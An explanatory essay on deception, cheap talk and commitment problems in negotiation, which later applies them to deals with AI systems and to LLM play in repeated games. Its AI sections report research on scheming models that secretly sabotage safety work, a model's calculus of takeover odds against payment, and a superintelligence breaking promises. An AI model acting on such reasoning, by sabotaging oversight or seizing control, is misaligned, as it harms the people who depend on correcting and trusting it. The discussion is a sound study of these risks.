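Refusing to lie also puts Rowena at a disadvantage, since she can't claim that her limit is 90. But if the machine were worth only 85 to Colin, that lie would prevent a deal worth 25.

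Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, measured how one-sided information affects offers. In their experiment, 110 pairs of students played four ultimatum games with sums of $13 to $47. A responder who refused an offer got a small fallback payment instead of nothing. Proposers who knew the size of this payment offered 41.2% of the sum on average, while those who never learned it offered 46.6%. Responders who didn't know the total also got lower offers, about 38.5% in the $47 game compared with 44.9% for those who knew it.

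### What unsupported statements can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different.

Suppose a builder knows how many days a job will take, and the client thinks anything from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The client wants to budget the right number of days, but the builder would like 10 more. If the client believed exact figures, the builder would add 10 to each. The client would learn to subtract 10, the builder would then add 20, and so on.

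A builder who wants more days than a job takes can still be honest about its rough length. The builder calls jobs of under 30 days "small" and longer ones "large", and the client budgets 15 days for a small job and 65 for a large one. A builder with a 30-day job would like 40 days, which is equally far from both budgets. Builders with shorter jobs prefer 15 and those with longer jobs prefer 65, so none of them gains by using the wrong word.

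| Extra days the builder wants | Most categories the client can believe | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 days |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 days |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 days |
| 25 or more | 1, so talk conveys nothing | 28.9 days |

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the version of the model used here, in which each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants. Even when the builder can exaggerate, the client budgets the right number of days on average, so the builder gets no extra days and both sides suffer from the larger errors. A builder known to be unable to lie would do better, so even a selfish person has a reason to want their statements checked.

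When two people haggle over a price, their interests are usually completely opposed. Every seller wants the buyer to think the seller's costs are high, so the buyer learns nothing from "I can't go below 90" alone. Talk can still help on points where the speaker has no stake. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

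A ruthless negotiator can exploit even shared interests. If Rowena and Colin both want early delivery, Colin can pretend to want it late and then "concede" the point in return for a lower price. *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) found that people used this kind of tactic in 28% of simulated negotiations.

### Why rational people miss good deals

Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, even when both are rational. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Their theorem assumes that both sides can walk away, that neither can prove how much it values the good, that either might value it more, and that no outsider subsidizes the deal.

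Lecture notes from Ohio State University work through a case in which the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Even under the best possible procedure, a sale happens only if it would create a gain of at least 25. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Rowena then does best to ask for two thirds of her cost plus 25, and Colin to bid two thirds of his value plus 8.3. If her cost is 60 and his value is 100, she asks for 65, he bids 75 and they trade at 70. If his value is only 80, he bids 61.7 and they lose a deal worth 20. Overall, 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gain is lost.

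If Rowena always asks for her true cost and Colin knows this, his best bid is two thirds of his value. The table shows each player's average gain per meeting, with Rowena's listed first. The averages include meetings that end without a sale.

| | Colin names his true limit | Colin shades his bid |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena names her true limit | 8.3, 8.3 | 3.7, 11.1 |
| Rowena shades her price | 11.1, 3.7 | 7.0, 7.0 |

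This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only Rowena is truthful, she loses almost half of what she would get if both shaded, although their total gain rises slightly. By the formula for deterring permanent defection, the two could sustain truthful offers if d is at least 0.68. But the formula assumes that each can tell whether the other was truthful, and they can't see each other's limits. At best, Rowena can notice over many deals that Colin's bids are suspiciously low.

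The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knows that the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, any fixed price between the two works. An outsider could also subsidise the trade, but in this example the smallest sufficient subsidy is 16.7 per meeting, as much as the average gain from perfect trade. No subsidy is needed when each side already owns half of the good. Each names a value, and whoever names the higher one buys the other's half for a third of the value they named. Neither knows whether they will be buying or selling, so the temptations to overstate and understate cancel.

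Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that the problem also disappears if an outside party sets the price and the goal is only to make the trades that both sides would accept at that price. They show that it returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015), efficient trade is often possible if an extra dollar can be worth more or less to people depending on how much money they have.

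### Facts that people can prove

If people can prove what they know, it tends to come out even when nobody has to reveal it. Suppose five used cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. They will pay the average, $6,000. The owner of the best car therefore shows an inspection report. The remaining cars are worth $5,000 on average, so the owner of the $8,000 car does the same. This continues until only the worst car has no report, and buyers can infer that it is worth $2,000. Economists call this unravelling.

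In practice, many sellers stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the reasons. Proof may cost money. If each inspection cost $1,500, the owners of the two worst cars would do better to skip it and sell at $3,000. Sellers may not know the quality of their own goods. Disclosure can also damage a whole industry, which is why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the harm from smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Making disclosure mandatory can discourage sellers from learning about their products. A drug company that has to publish everything it learns about side effects may run fewer studies of them.

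Unravelling also depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where senders could withhold a fact but not misstate it. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. It therefore makes sense to ask a ruthless actor for evidence that would be easy to produce if their claim were true, and to assume the worst if they don't produce it.

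### How often negotiators lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold facts but never lie. Real negotiators fall somewhere in between. Drawing on studies from 1999 and 2005, John estimates in *How to Negotiate with a Liar* that roughly half of negotiators lie when they have a motive and an opportunity.

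The share was higher in *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, in which Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray had pairs of online workers negotiate the sale of a used computer by text chat. In 246 pairs, only the seller knew about a defect that would cost $1,000 to repair. In 181 of these (74%), the seller lied about the defect or didn't mention it. Raising the maximum bonus from $1 to $12.50 did not clearly change how many of the dishonest sellers lied outright rather than keeping quiet.

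Sellers who deceived the buyer got better deals but felt guiltier, and they rated the experience 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among sellers whose buyers already knew about the defect. In another study of 228 pairs, the deceivers were less likely to choose to negotiate with the same person again. Guilt is still poor protection for the buyer, because it didn't stop most sellers from hiding the defect, and it led them to avoid the people they had deceived rather than make amends.

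In the experiment by Boles and colleagues, participants used deception in only about 14% of their opportunities, partly because the count includes games in which the other side already knew the facts. After two games, some responders learned how much money there had really been, and eleven of them found out that their proposer had deceived them. Those eleven accepted only 36% of the next offers, even though the offers averaged half of the sum. Fourteen responders who had also been deceived but never found out accepted 79%. At these rates, an exposed liar could expect about $4.50 from the next game, and an undetected one about $11.

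Punishing cost the deceived money too. Those who found out about the lie earned an average of $6.45 in that game, compared with $11.05 for those who didn't. The exact figures are unreliable because the comparison included only 25 pairs. Being found out didn't clearly make the liars more generous.

### Being tough without lying

A negotiator who gives up lying can still bargain hard. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of negotiations over how to divide a fixed amount. It found that people who made high demands and few concessions got better economic results (135 measured effects), while softer bargainers did better on feelings and relationships (30 measured effects).

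Toughness improved economic results most when the negotiators could see each other, when the other party was male, when they were told to maximise their own result, and when they knew the range of prices both sides could accept. The softer approach brought the best economic results when negotiators accurately matched the other side's concessions, which is close to tit for tat. Softness did not do better than toughness when failing to agree was likely and costly, although Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected it to.

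Friendly wording can also cost a negotiator money. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compares "warm and friendly" with "tough and firm" messages that make the same first offer. The researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist and got larger discounts with the tougher messages. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm buyers paid 15% more, according to HKUST (2022).

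Toughness can also backfire. *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*, which includes two experiments with 2,121 people, reports that ambitious first offers pull counteroffers toward them but also cause anger, which makes more negotiations fail. Both effects are smaller when there are more issues to settle. Most of this research covers single negotiations over one sum, so it may overstate how well toughness works between people who will deal with each other again.

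### Protections and where they fail

The simplest protection is to say nothing false but keep your limits private, and it works only if you do it consistently. If Rowena answers questions about her costs when the answer helps her and declines when it doesn't, Colin will learn what declining means. Silence also hides little when a fact is easy to prove, because Colin will assume that Rowena would have proved it if it helped her, which is known as unravelling. The other side can also follow the same rule and still mislead you. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish false statements and omissions from a third form of deception, which uses true statements to create a false impression. If Colin asks whether a car's transmission is sound and Rowena replies that the car started every morning last winter, she may have told the truth and still deceived him, so he should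 notice that she didn't answer the question.

You can disclose more if the other side does the same in matched steps, because this limits what you can lose before you notice that it isn't reciprocating. Rowena might say her limit is below 80 if Colin says whether his is above 80, and they could then narrow the ranges. But Colin can lie while she tells the truth. If she reveals that her limit is 60 and he claims his is 70, they will settle on 65, and she gains 5 instead of 20. If both give their figures to a mediator at the same time, neither has the advantage of speaking last, but both still have a reason to misstate their limits in their own favour. Either side can also stop disclosing once it has learned what it wanted, so it is sensible to leave the most sensitive facts until last.

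For some facts, evidence that a third party can check solves the problem of false steps. An invoice can show what Rowena paid for the machine, though nothing can prove how much Colin wants it. Such evidence helps honest sellers because other sellers' lies lower the price they can get. Suppose one computer in five has a $1,000 defect, and 74% of the sellers who know of one conceal it. A computer whose seller mentions no defect then has a 16% chance of having one, so a careful buyer will pay about $156 less for it than for one known to be sound. An honest seller with a sound computer therefore gains from any inspection that costs less than $156.

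The checker may have reasons to please whoever is being checked. Dranove and Jin describe how companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and how garages may pass cars that should fail emissions tests, because lenient garages attract more customers. Even unbiased checkers can mislead if the seller picks which results to show. If a seller gets three independent ratings with normally distributed errors and publishes only the highest, the published rating will be too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The remedy is to agree on the checker in advance and publish every result. Some authorities also test garages by sending in cars anonymously. Merely disclosing a conflict of interest may make things worse, because people don't discount biased advice enough and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate more.

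A deposit makes lying expensive. If hiding a defect gains a seller $1,000 and the buyer has a 50% chance of proving it later, a deposit of $2,000 removes the incentive to lie. If the chance is only 10%, the deposit has to be $10,000, twice the price of the computer when new. If false claims against the deposit give an honest seller a 10% chance of losing it, and a dishonest seller has a 50% chance, it has to be $2,500 rather than $2,000, and honest sellers lose $250 on average. Dranove and Jin note that warranties, which work in a similar way, are common for cars and televisions but rare for professional services, because clients often can't judge the quality even afterwards.

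Written conditions can make a deal possible even when neither side trusts the other's statements. Suppose Rowena says there is a 5% chance that the computer's graphics card will fail within 90 days, and Colin fears it is 40%. If she promises in writing to refund $1,000 if it fails, the promise has an expected cost of $50 by her estimate and an expected value of $400 by his. If she knows the card will fail, the promise will cost her $1,000, so Colin can learn more from her willingness to sign than from her statement. Conditions fail when the parties don't foresee the problem, can't agree on whether it has happened, or have no one to enforce the contract. A condition such as "if the product is safe" protects nobody unless the contract also says who will test it and how.

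### Does reliable honesty pay?

These protections take time and money, and people who trust each other can do without most of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point as part of his case for integrity. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman quotes Christiano's rule, which is to choose the action with the best consequences while pretending that choosing it makes everyone know that you are the kind of person who chooses it. If you consider breaking a promise, you count what you would have lost if the other person had known from the start that you would break it, since they would usually have refused the deal.

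Christiano argues that people form their expectations of you from their past dealings with you, your reputation, their experience of similar people, and their reading of your character. All of these depend to some extent on how you really behave, so treating others as if they could see your choice gives nearly the right answer, even though your choice can't change what they believed earlier. Some of these reasons rest on a disputed theory of rational choice, under which you should also consider how other people's predictions depend on the way you reason.

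Christiano argues that honesty can benefit you even when people would rarely discover a betrayal, because each discovery does more damage. If people would discover a betrayal only 5% of the time instead of 50%, they have about a tenth as much evidence about how you behave in such cases. Each discovery should therefore change their opinion about ten times as much, and anyone trying to deter betrayal has to punish it ten times as hard.

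That reply has a limit, because others can impose only so much punishment. In the earlier reputation example, even permanent defection by everyone could not deter a betrayal with less than about an 11% chance of becoming known. A ruthless actor who knows this will be honest only where discovery is likely.

Christiano's rule also allows some lies. He says he would probably lie if someone asked a question he didn't want to answer and declining would reveal the answer. That may be reasonable, but people who know his policy can't fully rely on his denials in those cases.

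The argument is strongest for someone who deals with many people, leaves records that others can check, and expects to be around for a long time.

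## What happens when one side may soon no longer need the other?

Someone who will soon not need anyone's trust has little reason to protect a reputation for honesty. Most of the protections described so far have the same weakness, because they depend on what each side can do to the other later.

### The last round

Cooperation breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last. If Rowena and Colin cooperate in all rounds of a ten-round game, each gets 30 points, but either could get 32 by defecting alone in round 10. Once both expect a defection in round 10, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in all ten and get 10 points each. Game theorists call this backward induction.

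A random ending blocks the argument, because no round is certain to be the last. But sometimes one side can see that the game is over even though nobody fixed a date. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the example of the European powers, which drove Native Americans off land promised to them by treaty once the tribes could no longer resist. This was the last round for the Europeans, and concern for their reputation evidently didn't stop them.

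### A chance to win outright

Now return to a game with a random ending and d = 0.9. Against tit for tat, Rowena expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from always defecting. Suppose that defecting also gives her a chance p of a decisive advantage, so that from the next round on Colin can neither resist nor retaliate. She then takes 10 points a round instead of 1, which is worth 100 in total. If she wins, defection brings her 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95, and if she doesn't, it brings the usual 14. On average it is worth

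95p + 14(1 − p) = 14 + 81p.

This exceeds 30 once p passes 16/81, or about 0.2. Even an almost 80% chance of failure doesn't deter her, because she loses 16 points if she fails and gains 65 if she wins.

Patience makes ordinary cooperation easier, but it hardly helps here, because a patient winner also values the later years of the prize. At d = 0.99 the threshold is 22%, and with these payoffs it never rises much above that.

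Suppose that Rowena's chance of winning is 2% today and rises by two percentage points every round. She has no reason to attack yet, but both of them know that she eventually will, however well Colin has treated her. If they can work out when she will attack, Colin gains nothing by cooperating in the round before, so he has a reason to defect first, and she has a reason to expect that. Backward induction then applies even though the game has no fixed end. Cooperation can last longer if neither knows when the advantage will come.

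Rowena may also stop needing Colin without defeating him. If there is a 50% chance of this after each round, the chance of another round in which his retaliation would matter is only 45% (0.9 × 0.5). This is less than the 50% needed to deter permanent defection.

### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

States face the same problem, since no world government makes them keep their agreements. War is destructive, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they have reasons to exaggerate or conceal their strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders felt almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not simply announce how good its army was,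 because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

Another part of the answer is the commitment problem, which is that a state may be unable to bind itself to an agreement it will later have a reason to break. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this helps explain long wars. He argues that uncertainty explains them poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

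Such a shift can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose a territory yields 10 a year, and Rowena and Colin value each year at 90% of the one before, so the territory is worth 100 in all. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. Colin has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to him. By next year Rowena's growth will have cut his chance to 10%, and she will then have to leave him only 0.1 × 80 = 8 to keep him from fighting. Even if she gives him this year's entire yield, waiting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2 to him, which is less than 40, so he does better to attack now.

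Rowena also expects only 40 from a war. She would promise Colin 45 in total to avoid one, and she may mean it. But next year she will have no reason to give him more than 8, and he knows this.

A slower shift doesn't have to lead to war. If Colin's chance of winning fell only to 42% by next year, giving him this year's yield would be just enough to make him wait. By repeating this, Rowena could bring his chance down to zero over five years without a fight.

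Powell finds the same mechanism in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that give their holder power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that in these models the rising side wants peace for now, because peace lets it keep growing. They point out that Germany and Japan went to war while rising, so the rule has important exceptions. Still, the rule means that good behaviour by a rising ruthless actor is weak evidence about what it will do later, because until the right moment comes, an actor waiting to break its word may behave the same as one that will always keep it.

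### Remedies and their limits

Splitting a deal into small steps works well against ordinary cheating, but does little to make a decisive win less attractive. If instalments cut Rowena's gain from defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 4, her threshold rises only from 20% to 21%. Limiting how much power she gains at each step helps more. For example, Colin could give her access to his equipment gradually, and stop while her chance of winning is still well below the threshold. This fails if her strength comes from sources he doesn't control, or if it can increase suddenly.

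If Rowena pays in advance, Colin doesn't have to trust her promises about later. But she can hand over only what she has or can borrow, and in the territory example a whole year's yield was not enough. If Colin instead pays her now for restraint later, he takes all the risk.

Collateral is something valuable that Rowena loses if she defects. The table shows how large the deposit must be for cooperating to be at least as good for her as defecting, depending on whether winning would let her take it back.

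| Chance of a decisive win | Defection is worth | Deposit needed if she always loses it | Deposit needed if a winner can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.1 | none | none |
| 30% | 38.3 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 54.5 | 24.5 | 49 |
| 90% | 86.9 | 56.9 | 569 |
| 100% | 95 | 65 | no deposit is enough |

Collateral therefore has to be out of a winner's reach. Colin could also arrange for part of the prize to be destroyed if Rowena betrays him. If that cuts the value of winning from 100 to 40, her threshold rises from 20% to 59%. But he might trigger the destruction by mistake, or use it to threaten her.

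A court can enforce agreements because it has more power behind it than either party, so it can't enforce them against someone strong enough to ignore or overthrow it. Anyone strong enough to enforce an agreement could also abuse that strength, so both parties need a reason to trust the enforcer.

### Paying early AI systems to cooperate

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that people don't want it to. Such a system may be weak today but later become powerful, or help build a powerful successor. People who make deals with it may therefore face the same commitment problem that states face with a rising power.

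Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned systems for their help while they are still weak. Schemers are systems that act strategically against their developers while appearing to cooperate. In its 2028 scenario, a schemer can do all of a company's software engineering but has little hope of taking control. It mostly does its work but quietly sabotages safety research. Nobody finds out, and the company deploys a more capable model that takes over.

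The company could have offered the earlier system a deal. The system would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees would pursue the system's interests within the law and without endangering people. The company would also train the system on documents about the deal, so that it knew about the deal in other tasks. Some payment could follow as soon as people had checked the system's help, but the foundation would invest most of the money until better tools could show whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

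Redwood Research argues that such a system has few good alternatives, because it will soon be replaced by a more capable model that may have quite different goals. The system can't make an agreement with a successor that doesn't exist yet, and it would find it difficult to secretly train the successor to share its goals.

Suppose that control of the future is worth 100 to the system, that it has a 1% chance of getting it, and that accepting a deal means giving up this chance. The chance is worth 1, so if the system sees a 20% chance that people will pay, any payment worth more than 1/0.2 = 5 is worth accepting. If its chance of control were 30%, the payment would have to exceed 30/0.2 = 150, which is more than control itself is worth. So a payment worth less than full control can be enough only if the system thinks people are more likely to pay than it is to win. A system that would be nearly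 as satisfied with a modest share as with everything would accept a smaller payment.

Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle. AI systems are not legal persons and can't enforce contracts themselves, which is why the proposal includes a foundation. People also often tell AI models things that aren't true, so a model may mistake a real offer for a trick. Admitting to misalignment is also risky for a system, because the company learns its secret and the system may not remember the conversation. Redwood Research suggests compensating systems for the admission itself, honouring small deals now, and adopting a signal that companies use only when telling the truth.

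Models might also claim to be schemers when they aren't, or agree to deals they can't keep. People could make payment depend on whether a model was really scheming and able to help, but they may not be able to tell until much later. Redwood Research recommends testing whether such deals work with current models.

### Giving AI systems a reason to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that misaligned systems gain more from trade than from conflict. They model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs a thousand times those used here. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and a human attack includes switching a system off or retraining it. A misaligned system already expects to be switched off or retrained under present law, so threats of further punishment don't deter it. A legal right not to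 be deleted would help little, because people would benefit from revoking it later.

Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other either, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine, if AI systems had the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack.

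That count ignores discounting. With discounting, no number of trades is enough unless the traders are very patient or trade very often, although Salib and Goldstein say it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. If d is the chance of another trade after each one, the trades are worth 3/(1 − d) in total, which reaches 5,000 only when d is at least 0.9994. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each year, they have to trade about 176 times a year. That seems feasible for an AI system with many customers, provided that the trades stay equally valuable.

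Even with enough trade, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AI systems rights early, before they are dangerous. People would have to give something up to do this, which would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

The argument also requires that AI systems continue to need people. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AI is better than people at every task. Suppose an AI system can earn $100 by spending an hour of computing time on research, and maintaining its own servers would also take it an hour. It then gains by paying a person anything less than $100 to do the maintenance, even if the person takes ten times as long. This no longer holds if the system has spare computing time, or if the energy that keeps people alive is worth more to it than their work.

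In the territory example, Colin would rather wait than fight if he could count on earning about 2.5 a year, starting next year, for work that Rowena couldn't get elsewhere. Large gains from trade today don't protect him if she will soon be able to do without him. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict, for example between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded. But human groups rarely stop needing each other entirely, so this evidence may not apply to AI.

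Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference to a system that could overpower humanity with little loss or risk, and that a less powerful system might use its wealth to reach that point. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would deny them the right to copy themselves freely. They suggest a mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would make a takeover less valuable. They expect that if granting rights early turned out to be a mistake, people would unite to override those rights after a frightening incident. This prospect may reassure people, but it also gives AI systems a reason to doubt that the rights will last.

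### Why a powerful system might not keep its word

Soares and Yudkowsky consider a different deal, in which people let an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a large share of the universe's resources. They expect it to break its promise, because by then nobody could punish it. They also doubt it would have a human sense of honour. In their account, humans evolved a general dislike of cheating from dealing repeatedly with the same people, and AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct.

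Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI would gain nothing by keeping a promise to the people who release it, even when a binding promise could benefit both sides. Suppose a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the AI. Even if the AI could bind itself, people could not tell whether it had, so they would release an AI that was going to break its promise just as readily as one that was going to keep it.

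They compare this to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, you should buy only if you are at least 80% sure it works. Dealers who know you can't tell a working car from a broken one will sell you a broken one.

Promises can work without later punishment if each side can verify how the other will decide. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round. People would face a harder task with an AI, because they would have to predict what it will decide once it is more capable. The AI itself may not know this, so even a sincere promise might not hold.

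This objection applies to deals that the AI must keep after it becomes powerful. Under Redwood Research's proposal, the AI helps first and people pay later, so the AI bears most of the risk of betrayal. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that weaker systems may keep deals. They also insist that people should not break promises to AI models, including the $2,000 tips that some users promised ChatGPT to get better answers. The objection still matters for help that people can't check right away, such as stopping sabotage. Redwood Research answers that the system gets paid only if people control the future, so it has a reason to help them stay in control.

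The three positions rest on different assumptions.

| | Power | Detection | Human credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | The system has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control | People can check some help now and much of the rest later | The main obstacle, but probably one that people can overcome |
| Salib and Goldstein | Both sides would lose heavily in a conflict and still gain from trade | Courts can tell whether each side kept a small contract | Law and the gains from trade give people reasons to keep their word |
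| Soares and Yudkowsky | The system will eventually be able to take what it wants | People can't tell which systems would keep a promise | People should keep their word, but that won't make a superintelligence keep its own |

A company that hopes to make such deals should start building its credibility well before it needs them. In the earlier example, a system that sees a 20% chance of receiving the partial share it is promised has no reason to accept the deal once its own chance of control passes 20%. If it sees a 60% chance of receiving the share, a deal remains possible until its chance of control reaches 60%.

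## Do AI models get exploited when they cooperate?

Cooperative language models do get exploited in some experiments where they bargain or play repeated games. This happens mainly when the relationship is very short, when they act on other models' promises, or when they keep contributing to a common fund whatever the others do. But several recent models retaliate almost as reliably as tit for tat, which makes them hard to exploit in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

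### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments modelled on Axelrod's, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Google Gemini model and one OpenAI model. The classic strategies included tit for tat, GRIM and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply.

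Every agent played every other, and each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance of the match ending and the history of the match, and was told to maximise its total score. It had to give a reason and then a move, and the models did this almost 32,000 times. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase, copies of the higher-scoring strategies could replace copies of the others.

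| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated | Gemini's places, first to last phase | OpenAI's places, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player always present | 84% | 87% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 |
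| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |
| Models from three companies, 10% | 93% | 96% | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3 |

If a game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the continuation probability d is 0.25, well below the 1/2 needed to deter permanent defection. Against tit for tat, always cooperating then averages 4.0 points per game and always defecting averages 5.3. If the chance of ending is 10%, d is 0.9 and always cooperating earns more than twice as much as always defecting. Gemini's play changed with d largely in line with the theory, while OpenAI's model cooperated at least as much in the shortest games as in the longest.

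OpenAI's model would have died out in the 75% tournament even if it had been better at retaliating. Tit for tat, GRIM and every other strategy that opens with cooperation died out too, because most matches ended before anyone could retaliate. The only survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. Gemini also gained little by winning, since in the last two phases almost everyone defected all the time and earned about 1 point a round.

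In that tournament, Gemini averaged 2.207 points a round and OpenAI's model 2.171. These close scores are weak evidence that the elimination was accidental, because Gemini's average appears to include the last phases, when there were hardly any players left to exploit, while OpenAI's model was eliminated after the second phase. In the first phase, a constant defector could expect about 3.6 points a round and a constant cooperator about 2.3.

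The selection rule also exaggerated differences by squaring each strategy's score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 20% above average grew by 44%. It then rounded to whole agents, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. The unchanged numbers of agents in the 25% tournaments are therefore weak evidence that the strategies did equally well. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that their makers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

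The seventh tournament had 20 agents, with four copies each of five players: three companies' models, the Bayesian program and a random player. Of the tournaments where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it was the only one in which OpenAI's model finished with fewer copies than it started with. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which went from four copies to five, was the most forgiving model. After cooperating with an opponent that defected, it cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini.

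Claude 3 Haiku is too forgiving to meet the conditions for a partner strategy at d = 0.9. At the rates measured, a constant defector would average about 3.3 points a round against it and leave it with about 0.4. Claude probably did well because so few of its opponents defected constantly. OpenAI's model roughly meets the conditions, since it was slower to resume cooperating after its own defections.

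In a sample of the models' written reasons, about 95% of Gemini's and 76% of those from OpenAI's model mentioned how long the game might last. In the 75% tournament, the sample contained only one case in which Gemini mentioned the game's length and still cooperated. The reason it gave put the expected length at four rounds instead of the correct 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take mistakes like this as evidence that the written reasoning influences the move. That is plausible, but it is hard to establish only from the fact that the reasons match the moves.

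### How newer models play

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani at Microsoft tested language models against a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. The models matched or outperformed the best of them. The models tended to cooperate first, retaliate and sometimes forgive. When an opponent changed strategy mid-match, the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds, compared with 5.4 for people.

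That comparison is unreliable, because it involved only ten people and the paper elsewhere concludes that models adapt more slowly than people. The paper also reports that the model averaged 4.25 against opponents with a fixed strategy while cooperating 81% of the time. If 4.25 means points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models were told the number of rounds. They behaved similarly in auctions and other competitive games, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

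| Model | Cooperated overall | After the other side cooperated | After the other side defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the table, is hard to exploit. After an opponent defects, it cooperates far less often than the 1/3 limit for generous tit for tat, and at these rates a constant defector would average only about 1.2 points a round against it. GPT-5 Nano is just as hard to exploit, but two copies playing each other would each earn little more than 1 point a round, instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

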